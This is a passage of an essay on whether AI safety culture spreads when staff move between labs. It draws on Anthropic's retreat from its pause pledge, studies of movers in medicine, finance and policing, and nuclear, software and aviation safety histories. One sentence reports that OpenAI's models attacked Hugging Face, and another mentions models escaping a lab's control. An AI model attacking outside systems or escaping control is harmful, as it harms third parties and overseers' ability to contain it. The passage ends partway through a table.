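Joint testing and embedded evaluators have so far mainly involved the two highest-ranked labs in the index, much as safety staff have gathered at labs that were already careful. That may soon change, because Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This requirement would at least give an outside auditor access to xAI, but the audit's value will depend on what xAI has to show and whether anyone acts on the findings.

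### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. It turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

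Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. A slower laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic expected, and some of the planned safeguards were beyond any single company. A report by the research organisation RAND says that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

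Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The races described earlier follow the same logic, which any lab can use to justify continuing.

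Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment. He also thought the old policy gave the company a bad incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs.

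Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Yudkowsky, quoted in a discussion of the article, said he had never trusted the policy. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, was more sympathetic. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities.

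Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept much of it. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's more effective safeguard at a similar cost. It also agreed to publish a list of safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the new reports.

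Some companies had moved first, including Google DeepMind, whose provision on competitors' risks was already in the version that METR compared in December 2025. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, and one of its reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Published policies can evidently spread lower standards as easily as higher ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the Institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

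Anthropic probably employs more of the field's experienced safety researchers than any other lab, but they did not secure this commitment, and they may not all have wanted it. Karnofsky spent months in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, trying to get companies to adopt such policies. He later pushed for about a year to change this one because he believed the new version would do more for safety. The cautious people a lab hires may disagree about what caution requires, or change their minds about a promise once they see its drawbacks.

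The safety staff may have had more influence on how Anthropic made the change. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind. This openness helps outsiders, but it doesn't stop a launch. Williams and Freund note that under the new policy Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and still release the model.

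## Measured studies of whether movers bring their norms or adopt new ones

Other occupations offer better evidence than AI labs on whether people who change workplaces keep their own standards or adopt those of their new colleagues. The careers of a few well-known safety researchers can't show this, but thousands of cardiologists, financial advisers and police officers change workplaces and leave records of what they did before and after. Researchers can compare these movers with similar people who went elsewhere, although treatment choices and misconduct are only rough counterparts of caution about an AI launch.

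### Cardiologists who change region

American doctors treat similar patients very differently from one region to the next. After a heart attack, a cardiologist can send the patient for early catheterisation or start with drugs and wait. In catheterisation, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to study whether cardiologists made this choice differently after moving. Of the 19,945 cardiologists in the records between 1998 and 2012, 3,089 moved to another region.

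The obvious worry is that aggressive doctors move to aggressive regions, which would make it look as if the region had changed them. Molitor therefore compared cardiologists who started in the same region and later went to different ones. Before they moved, those bound for more aggressive regions treated patients much as the others did. Afterwards they diverged at once:

change in a cardiologist's own rate ≈ 2/3 × (destination's rate − origin's rate)

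Molitor measured each rate as the share of heart attack patients who get a catheterisation within two days, and left the mover's own patients out of the regional figures. A cardiologist who moves from a region with a 40% rate to one with a 50% rate would raise their own rate by nearly seven percentage points. In Molitor's published article (2018), the first-year change is 0.6 to 0.8 points for each point of difference. In the working paper, the figure was higher for hospitals (0.78) than for regions. Healthcare Economist (2022), a blog, also notes that the hospital mattered more than the surrounding area.

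Gradual learning from new colleagues doesn't seem to explain the change. The doctors' habits didn't drift for several years, as they should have if that were the cause, and those who moved late in their careers changed no less than those who moved early, though they probably should have. A lack of equipment doesn't explain the change either, because 89% of the patients went to hospitals that could do the procedure, and the results for those hospitals alone were about the same. Molitor couldn't identify the exact cause, but something about the new workplace changed the doctors' decisions almost as soon as they arrived.

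Doctors who moved to less aggressive hospitals kept more of their old habits than doctors who moved to more aggressive ones. Early catheterisation is an invasive procedure as well as a check, and neither doing it nor holding off is clearly more cautious. So I don't think we can infer from this finding whether movers are more likely to keep cautious habits or incautious ones.

The third of the gap that doctors kept is as relevant to AI labs as the two-thirds they gave up. Suppose people who move from a careful lab to a careless one also keep a third of the difference between the two. If they make up a tenth of the new lab's staff, they raise its average standard by only a thirtieth of the gap, unless they also influence their colleagues. Molitor's study can't show whether movers do this, because one cardiologist is a tiny part of a region and the study measures only the region's effect on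 the mover.

The comparison with AI labs is loose in other ways too. A cardiologist on call makes the same kind of decision many times a year, whereas safety researchers mostly advise on a few launches that someone else decides on, so they have less room to keep old habits. But the cardiologists don't seem to have chosen regions based on how doctors there treated heart attacks. Someone who leaves a lab in protest at its attitude to risk presumably holds their views more firmly and might keep more than a third of them.

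### Misconduct that spreads between colleagues

An early draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) opens with the story of Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage notorious for fraud that was eventually forced out of the industry. Many of its advisers then moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. This doesn't prove that the newcomers corrupted their colleagues, because firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have had dishonest staff.

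Dimmock and colleagues studied mergers to separate influence from choice, because a merger gives people coworkers they didn't pick. Suppose a firm with honest advisers in Atlanta and Boston buys a rival with offices in both cities. The rival's Atlanta office has a history of misconduct and its Boston office doesn't. If the buyer's own advisers in Atlanta then behave worse than those in Boston, the firm's pay, rules and reasons for merging can't explain the difference, because both offices share them.

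The draft covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. In the published version, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. The absolute increase is small because misconduct is rare: 1.8% of advisers in the draft's sample committed it in the three years after a merger, and a 37% increase would raise that to about 2.5%. In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, Dimmock and Gerken (2018) calculate that each case leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues.

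The result is unlikely to be due to chance. For the draft, the researchers randomly assigned advisers to offices within their firm 5,000 times, in simulation, and no run produced an effect even half as large as the real one.

In 2019, Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart found a similar pattern in London's Metropolitan Police, using records of about 35,000 officers and staff from 2011 to 2014. Officers who change groups also change the mix of peers around their colleagues. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* reports that for every 10% rise in misconduct among an officer's peers, the officer's own misconduct rose by nearly 8% over the next three months. The records show allegations, some of which may have been false.

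The main challenge to this finding is a study of 3,475 police officers in Dallas. Simpson and Kirk, in *Is police misconduct contagious?*, used more than a million emergency calls from 2013 and 2014 to work out which officers had answered calls together. They found no sign that working alongside colleagues with a record of misconduct made officers more likely to misbehave. Both studies could be right, because they measured different kinds of contact. Officers in the same group see each other for months and may learn what their colleagues get away with, while two officers who answer a call together may part an hour later. The London result may also partly reflect something that members of a group share, such as a supervisor who records more complaints. Either way, the Dallas result is a reason not to assume that the London figure applies everywhere.

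### Whether good conduct spreads as easily

All three studies are about bad conduct, whereas the hope for AI labs is that caution will spread. The research on financial advisers offers little support for that hope. McQuater reports in *Viral actions* that Dimmock and colleagues found no significant evidence that good conduct is contagious. In *How one shady employee can poison the workplace*, Ben-Achour (2018) quotes Gerken as saying that bad employees who join a good office "kind of keep their stripes".

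Gerken's explanation is that most advisers behave well most of the time, so nobody learns much from seeing one more do so. Misconduct is surprising, and when a colleague earns a bonus for it or is punished lightly, others revise their view of whether it is worth the risk.

If Gerken is right, rare behaviour with visible consequences is what spreads, and at a careless lab the rare behaviour is caution. An engineer there may never have seen anyone delay a launch because of a strange test result. A new hire who does so and keeps their job shows colleagues that it's possible, while firing the new hire for it, as Devin Kim says happened at xAI, shows them that it isn't. How managers respond to the first objection might therefore matter more than the objection itself.

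Safety practices also differ from honesty because they require skill, such as knowing how to run a thorough evaluation. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that advisers learn techniques from one another, including ways to avoid getting caught. Useful techniques could presumably spread the same way, at least where people have a reason to use them.

The London study is a little more encouraging. When the number of officers with a misconduct record in a group fell, the remaining officers became less likely to misbehave. But this shows only that removing bad examples helps, not that adding good ones would.

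Dishonest advisers changed little when they worked with honest colleagues, while cardiologists changed a lot. One likely reason is that advisers hide their misconduct, so colleagues have little chance to correct it, whereas other staff can see how a cardiologist treats a patient. If so, a lab can more easily change a newcomer's habits in work that others can see, such as a written test report, than in private judgements about which results to pursue.

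These findings also apply to employees who don't work on safety. Those employees make up the vast majority of a lab's staff, have their own expectations about how much testing is enough, and change jobs too. If carelessness spreads more easily than care, a lab that hires three safety researchers from a careful rival and fifty engineers from a careless one could end up less careful than before. Skimping on testing is different from fraud, so the size of any such effect is a guess.

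### Which firms hire people with a record

People don't choose their colleagues in a merger, but in most job changes the worker and the employer choose each other. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Individual firms were fairly strict, and roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. But 44% of those advisers found another job in the industry within a year.

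Egan and colleagues compared departing advisers who had misconduct records with advisers who had none and left the same firm in the same county and year. The first group tended to join firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records. These firms paid less and were less likely to fire someone for new misconduct. The pattern also held when a firm closed and everyone there had to find work, so it doesn't depend on comparing advisers who lost their jobs with colleagues who chose to leave. NBER's *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* describes an industry that partly undoes the discipline its firms impose.

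The cardiologists showed no such sorting. Employers are unlikely to reject a cardiologist over a slightly high catheterisation rate, but they can look up an adviser's disciplinary record, and many will reject a bad one. AI safety looks more like the advisers' case, because researchers often say publicly why they left, so labs know their views before hiring them. A careless lab can decline to hire someone who resigned from a rival over safety. The advisers' experience suggests that employers' preferences may matter as much to sorting as where cautious people want to work, though discussions of sorting tend to focus on the latter.

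A firm may also hire someone for reasons unrelated to their norms. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) notes that a significant share of the money an adviser manages follows them to a new firm, which gives the adviser bargaining power. A firm might overlook a bad record to get those clients. Similarly, a lab that wants an engineer's knowledge of training large models may pay little attention to the engineer's habits.

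Advisers' records are public, yet firms with many offenders stay in business. Egan and colleagues think this is partly because some customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. They found that misconduct was more common at firms that serve ordinary savers and in counties with older, less educated populations. Published safety ratings of AI labs could have the same weakness. A company buying AI for its legal department may read them, but most people who use a free chatbot probably won't.

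Financial regulators treat hiring as a risk. According to the 2015 draft by Dimmock and colleagues, a brokerage that employs many former staff of disciplined firms has to meet extra requirements. Such a rule would be hard to write for AI labs, since nobody keeps an official record of which labs have been careless.

### Skill that stays behind

A mover who keeps their standards may still do the job less well. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied about 200 heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. Many operated at more than one hospital during the same period, which let the researchers compare the same surgeon in different places. The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the fewer of their patients died there. Operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Some of what the surgeons learned seems to have depended on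 the particular hospital, perhaps on its equipment or the nurses and anaesthetists they worked with.

A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new operation came into use. Experience with the new operation improved their results more than experience with related ones, but its benefit was also more specific to the hospital where they gained it. Something similar may be true of dangerous-capability evaluations. A researcher who has spent a year testing one lab's models for hacking skills knows that lab's tools and the quirks of its models, and much of that knowledge will be useless elsewhere. A general sense of when a low score looks suspicious should be more useful at another lab.

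New workers also take time to learn where the local dangers are. Research on workplace injuries in construction and many other industries has repeatedly found that people are more likely to get hurt in their first months in a job than later. An experienced builder knows how to work safely in general, but not which part of a new site floods or which foreman ignores complaints. A safety researcher who changes labs likewise has to learn which tests the engineers take seriously and who can actually stop a launch.

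Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, looked at star security analysts, who research companies' shares for investment banks. Analysts who changed employers got worse immediately, and stayed worse for at least five years. The data, which cover 1988 to 1996 according to Groysberg and Nanda (2004), show that much depended on where they went and with whom:

| Type of move | Effect on a star analyst's performance |
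|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities, or without colleagues | The sharpest declines |
| To a firm with equal capabilities | A decline lasting two years |
| To a firm with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

Groysberg (2011) concluded in a column for managers that the organisation often makes the individual successful, rather than the reverse. However, the analysts chose their moves, so selection could bias this comparison more than the one from mergers. A bank that hires a whole team may pick an unusually good one, and a star who moves alone to a weaker firm may already have been in trouble.

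If safety researchers are like these analysts, they lose the most skill when they move alone from a strong lab to a weak one. In the total-risk model's invented example, that move helped most, cutting total risk from 16.2% to 14.5%. If the researcher were only half as effective at the new lab, total risk would still fall, but only to 15.5%. The researcher would need to stay long enough to rebuild the lost skill, and safety researchers often leave sooner than that.

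### Numbers, rank and rules

The cardiologists mostly adapted to their new workplaces, while the advisers and London police officers influenced the people around them. One difference is how many people arrived. In an average merger in the 2015 draft, 128 advisers from the bought firm and 184 from the buyer shared 12 offices, or about 11 and 15 people per office. There were enough newcomers to form a culture of their own. Dimmock and colleagues also found that the larger office influenced the smaller one more than the other way around, though the statistical evidence was weak.

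A single safety researcher who joins a lab with thousands of employees is in the cardiologist's position. The same person could make up a large part of a small team, as one hire would at xAI, and might change how that team works without changing the company. Weak evidence also suggests that advisers influenced each other more when they were similar in age or shared an ethnicity. Engineers might likewise listen more to a safety researcher who has trained large models than to one who hasn't.

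Moving as a group helps with both influence and skill. The researchers who followed Jan Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic already knew how to work together, and they could keep their old standards among themselves while they got to know everyone else. But the lab they leave loses several people at once. A careless lab that wanted to improve quickly would benefit from hiring a team, but would probably have trouble persuading one to come.

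Findings on seniority may differ because the studies examined different ranks. In the 2015 draft of the merger study, a branch supervisor's history of misconduct made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the other advisers' histories. Egan and colleagues found that advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct at firms whose executives had records of it. The merger study couldn't detect that influence because it compared offices within the same firm, which all have the same executives. The higher rate could also come from executives with misconduct records hiring people like themselves. In the Chicago police, *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct* traces misconduct from managers to the officers under them, which suggests that rank can also matter closer to the front line.

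Cardiologists who moved late in their careers adapted about as much as those who moved early, so long experience alone is no reason to expect a veteran to resist a new lab's habits. A safety researcher who controls hiring, testing time or the release decision probably has more influence than one with a long record and no such control.

The new workplace's rules and routines may matter most. The cardiologists' habits changed in the first year and then held steady, as one would expect if people respond more to how a workplace runs than to what they gradually learn there. If a lab requires a full set of evaluations before every launch and lets colleagues see the results, a careless engineer who joins could come most of the way to its standard within months. A careful researcher could become less careful just as fast at a lab with no such requirement.

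## How staff carried safety culture in nuclear power, software and aircraft making

The example of American nuclear power is more hopeful. In the years after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, hundreds of veterans of the US Navy's nuclear programme took jobs in the civilian industry. Many people in the industry believe the veterans brought the navy's standards with them.

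### The nuclear navy and INPO

Zack Pate commanded nuclear submarines and worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme. He later headed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which electricity companies founded nine months after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect their own plants. In a letter to a historian, Pate (2015) counted 65 veterans of Rickover's programme among INPO's 400 or so employees in about 1990, including nine of its top 11 executives. At some plants, veterans made up more than half of the control-room operators, and two retired admirals in a row chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

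There were so many veterans that they kept some of the personal standing people usually lose when they change jobs. In 1989, a few weeks before INPO and its foreign counterparts were due to launch a world association in Moscow, an official at the Department of Energy ordered INPO to stop. Pate reached the energy secretary, James Watkins, at home that Saturday and had a signed retraction by Monday morning. Both men had held the same post under Rickover, though they hadn't known each other in the navy.

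Pate was arguing that Rickover deserved more credit and recalling events from decades earlier, so his headcounts are easier to believe than his view that Rickover's people played "a major role" in taking American plants from among the worst in the world to among the best. Other tributes go further and credit one man. One published by the American Nuclear Society says that Dennis Wilkinson, INPO's first chief executive, brought about "vast improvements" through his "dogged insistence on excellence". Wilkinson had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine.

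But the four men running the reactor at Three Mile Island when the accident began were nuclear navy veterans too. They had learned not to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, fill with water. When it seemed to be filling, they cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. A navy background wasn't enough to protect a plant, and their habit of keeping the tank from filling, which made sense on a submarine, may have made the accident worse.

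After 1979 the veterans could work through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes inspection teams of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from electricity companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two reviewing their findings. The borrowed staff return to their own companies afterwards. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, estimates that the industry would lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

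These loans may be the most useful part of the history for anyone who wants to raise minimum safety standards. Unlike a permanent move, a loan does little harm to the company that makes it, because the employee returns having seen how other plants work. Sorting also matters less, because INPO decides where people are needed and gives priority to the worst-performing plants.

### Why the plants listened

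INPO's inspectors can only recommend changes, but once a year its president meets privately with the companies' chief executives and tells them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. At the time of the oil spill commission's report, 10% to 15% of plants got a 3 or a 4, and an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why in the meeting. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive says in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO also shares its evaluations with the industry's collective insurer, so a bad evaluation can raise a company's premiums.

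*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), the main history of this period, draws on more than 100 interviews to describe the appalling safety practices that were common before the accident, and gives INPO much of the credit for changing them. The title refers to the companies, which were hostages because an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

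Other writers give more credit to the industry's opponents and to the government. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to find the faults in particular plants. It also points to the tighter regulation that followed the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says that NRC interventions restored a good safety culture at several plants, even though it accuses the NRC of having a poor one itself.

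The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, supports the view that INPO needed the regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's peer pressure worked only after the plant had stopped earning money, when INPO pressed the company's board to act and the top executives left.

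Military methods could also spread without veterans. In 1984, after a new law gave the NRC a reason to move quickly, its staff proposed a training rule for plant workers based on an approach the Department of Defense already used. INPO had begun accrediting training programmes the previous summer. So much changed within a few years that nobody can say how much of the improvement the veterans caused. They probably brought the standards and were many of the people who could recognise a badly run plant, while the chief executives, the insurer and the NRC gave the plants reasons to improve.

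### Google's reliability engineers

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's way of keeping its services running. Its central tool is the error budget. If the managers of a service decide that it should be available 99.9% of the time, its error budget is the other 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can keep launching new features until outages use up those minutes. Launches then stop until the service is reliable again. After a serious failure, engineers write a "blameless" review, which looks for causes without accusing anyone, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes.

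For its book on SRE, Google interviewed employees who had worked in dangerous industries, including a nuclear engineer from a US submarine, a safety consultant from British nuclear power, a developer of air traffic control software and a lifeguard. The resulting chapter, *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, concludes only that older industries "likely inspired some of the practices" Google uses. None of the interviewees describes introducing a practice at Google, and some of the practices they describe are contrary to Google's. On the submarine, operating a valve took an operator, a supervisor and a third person on the phone to the watch officer, because the navy didn't trust automation, whereas Google's reliability engineers automate whatever they can.

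The origins of blameless reviews are clearer, but the idea seems to have reached Google's book at least partly through writing. Google's *Postmortem Culture* says that the approach began in healthcare and avionics. In a comment on Tom's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, a reader claims to have coined the term "blameless postmortem" in a blog post for the online marketplace Etsy, and Google's book cites that post.

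### How SRE left Google

For years, hiring was one of the few ways other companies could learn how site reliability engineering (SRE) worked. A talk abstract, IT Revolution's *Lessons Learned from a Parallel Universe* (2016), describes the discipline as having matured "sequestered" inside companies like Google and Facebook. Björn Rabenstein, a reliability engineer at Google until 2013, applied SRE methods at the music service SoundCloud and discussed on Software Engineering Radio (2016) what had and hadn't worked. Google published its book on SRE the same year, which let anyone read about practices such as error budgets.

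The book spread further than the people could, but reading it gave no one the authority to enforce anything. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, a group of engineers read it in 2016 and persuaded enough managers to let them try its methods. They ran workshops across the company, and many teams set reliability targets. *Tracing SRE's journey in Zalando* (Alves, 2021) explains why the targets had little effect on how teams built software. Engineers had set most of them, and product managers couldn't connect them to what customers wanted. Senior managers heard about the project but weren't directly involved, so they had no real motivation to uphold the targets. A single team had more success in 2018 and 2019, and by 2020 it was growing into a department.

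Former Google staff ran into similar trouble when they arrived in person. In Google's *Life of An SRE*, a podcast episode with three of them, Carla Geisser describes companies that hire a dozen reliability engineers and scatter them around the organisation, where "none of them can get traction". Laura Nolan says that a lone reliability engineer on a development team ends up doing the team's chores. Teams did adopt some of what they brought. At her first job after Google, Nolan started a weekly meeting, new to her team, about what had gone wrong in the running service and what looked risky in the days ahead. Starting a meeting like this takes much less permission than stopping a launch.

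Geisser's clients had often read the book already and wanted to begin with reliability targets, though some of them barely knew how their systems were behaving. She could tell them to start with basic monitoring. Clients could learn the vocabulary from the book, but they needed the former employee's judgement about what to do first. A dangerous-capability evaluator might bring the same kind of tacit knowledge to a new lab.

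Niall Murphy, one of the book's editors, cautions that people can't carry their habits to a new employer unchanged. In *SRE in the Real World*, he and Suriar tell laid-off Google engineers that the cultural shift is harder than learning new tools. They estimate that establishing SRE takes about two years, with few benefits in the first 18 months. They also advise newcomers to stop saying "At Google we", because it marks them as outsiders.

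Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE) says that error budgets take the politics out of arguments between reliability engineers and developers. Kroll and colleagues disagree, arguing that SRE was itself a political movement that persuaded leaders to commit in advance to putting a reputation for reliability ahead of the next launch. Leaders can often still override the budget, but SRE culture deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. An engineer who wants to stop a launch can therefore point to a commitment that leaders have already made, rather than just ask for a delay.

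### Boeing after the merger

In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, a rival whose airliner business was failing. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president, and people joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. Over the next few years, Boeing's management focused more on costs and returns to shareholders. Boeing's engineers went on strike for 40 days in 2000. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, the centre of its airliner business, to Chicago. Stonecipher said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would be run like a business rather than a great engineering firm.

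That much is documented. Many former employees and journalists now say it led to the two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The dates don't fit this story well. Stonecipher left in 2005, and Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 under Jim McNerney, who had come from General Electric and 3M. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the MAX crashes, had joined Boeing as an intern in 1985. Phil Condit, the chief executive who agreed to the merger and moved the headquarters, had also spent his career at Boeing. The old culture had flaws too, since a fault in the rudder controls of earlier 737s probably caused fatal crashes in 1991 and 1994.

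Competition could also explain much of what happened at Boeing. Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Updating the 737 was much quicker than designing a new aircraft. Kroll and colleagues say Boeing suppressed safety work on the MAX because of business pressure, which a company can face without a merger.

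The long delay before the crashes doesn't rule out the newcomers' influence as a cause. If newcomers change a culture, the change should outlast them, because the managers they promote go on to promote others. But an explanation that would fit a crash after three years or after twenty is very hard to test. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that within several years a few senior newcomers, with willing partners already at the top, changed what Boeing rewarded. Whether this caused the crashes is much less certain.

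Even the narrower claim should worry an AI lab. A new chief operating officer can set launch dates, budgets and promotions from the first month, while a new safety researcher has to persuade people. A count of safety staff who move between labs would not include the chief operating officer.

### What happens to the other labs after an accident

The people who changed these organisations were senior or had the backing of someone senior. They also had numbers that managers watched, such as a plant's grade, the minutes left in an error budget or the return to shareholders. AI labs have many test scores, but none measures the risk of a catastrophe as directly as a clock measures downtime. An error budget also treats a certain amount of failure as acceptable, and nobody would accept that for models escaping a lab's control.

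The bigger difference is in how one company's accident affects the others. According to the NRC's 2026 report, electricity companies support INPO because the actions of any one of them affect them all. The oil spill commission, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, similarly said that the oil industry's reputation and perhaps survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". This gives companies a selfish reason to lend their best staff to the weakest performers in their industry.

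AI labs have much less reason to do so. When INPO began, most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an accident elsewhere brought them no new customers. A business that loses confidence in one AI lab can switch to another within days. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training and took on the cost of extra monitoring, while its rivals could carry on. Lending staff would also be riskier for labs. INPO forbids its members to use what they learn for competitive advantage, but an engineer who has spent two weeks inside a rival lab will still know how it trains its models. The Oil & Gas Journal raised similar doubts about an INPO for oil, where companies would worry about exposing proprietary information and breaking competition law. Outside evaluators such as METR avoid part of this problem because they don't sell models of their own.

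A large enough AI disaster could still harm all the labs, if governments responded with strict rules for all of them or the public turned against the whole industry. Kroll and colleagues think that technology companies recognise this shared risk unevenly at best, and that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, through regulation for example. The electricity companies weren't especially far-sighted either, since they learned from the Three Mile Island accident that "we sink or swim together", as one executive in the Claims Journal article puts it.

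## What safety researchers say about where to work

INPO could send a borrowed engineer to whichever nuclear plant most needed one. Nobody assigns safety researchers to AI labs this way, so they choose where to work, and several have published their reasons. Some want more safety staff at Google DeepMind, some want them concentrated at Anthropic, and others want them to leave the labs. Readers can check the arguments, but mostly have to trust the writers' accounts of life inside the labs.

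### The case for spreading out

In 2024 the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind. His main reason was that Anthropic has the stronger safety culture, which makes it a more pleasant place for them to work, so they will tend to choose it even when they could do more good elsewhere. He had heard that many joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind at all, though he had no first-hand evidence.

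Xu also thought Google DeepMind might well build the most capable models, because it had plenty of talent and owned its computers. Anthropic rented its computing power, and a supplier such as Amazon could one day start a competing lab and stop renting to Anthropic. He conceded that safety staff at Google DeepMind would face more politics and bureaucracy and might get less research done, but he doubted that most of a safety researcher's impact comes from their own research.

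The worry about rented computers has not been borne out so far, since Anthropic's models are now among the strongest. The sorting argument doesn't depend on that worry. One forum participant guessed that 55% of the best safety researchers in effective altruism work at Anthropic. If that is even roughly right, the imbalance is large.

Two members of Google DeepMind's safety staff agreed with Xu and invited readers to join them, as might be expected of people who work there. Another commenter wrote that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had backed a "CERN for AI", an international project modelled on the physics laboratory, and that the company's governance team had written about international coordination. Anthropic had said very little on the subject. But Google controls Google DeepMind, so the commenter wasn't sure how much Hassabis's opinion would count.

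### The case for gathering in one place

In several replies to Xu, commenters defended concentration. They argued that strong researchers learn from each other and criticise each other's work, so the twentieth to join a good team may achieve more than the first to join a weak one. The stock analysts who kept their performance when they moved with colleagues offer some support for this view, as does the work that Jan Leike's former team went on to do together at Anthropic. One commenter also guessed that Anthropic gives each of its safety researchers more computing power.

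The same commenter reversed Xu's point about influence, arguing that a researcher who wants to change how a lab makes decisions may have a better chance at Anthropic because Google DeepMind is much larger and more bureaucratic.

A commenter whom others called Ray took this furthest, after spending tens of hours trying to understand and influence both organisations. Ray thought Anthropic's safety culture wasn't yet good enough but might become so, whereas Google DeepMind was "too intractably far gone". Ray believed that a large organisation follows its general incentives regardless of its official procedures, unless people inside it understand this and work against it. Ray therefore thought safety researchers should try to make Anthropic the one lab with a good enough culture. Ray found it hard to explain why one such lab would help the world, and invited people at Google DeepMind to disagree,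 but recognised that confidentiality might stop them.

The missing explanation matters because one excellent lab makes a careless one safer only if its methods or policies spread. Ray also listed signs that would show Anthropic had crossed the threshold, including a plan to campaign, in some circumstances, for the government to shut down AI development for 20 years or more. Anthropic has since dropped even its own promise to pause, so by that test, years of gathering safety staff there haven't been enough to cross the threshold.

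Whether any lab's culture can be good enough depends partly on how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could manage if safety mostly requires care and excellent operations, but he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

### Weak links and overlapping defences

One commenter thought the choice depended on whether safety at a lab is more like an O-ring or Swiss cheese. In an O-ring process, everything fails if any part fails, as when a failed rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the Swiss cheese model, each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the layers line up.

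To see how this affects the choice of lab, suppose safety has five parts, each of which works 90% of the time at a careful lab and 50% of the time at a careless one. Suppose also that a new hire can make one part work every time.

| How the five parts combine | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
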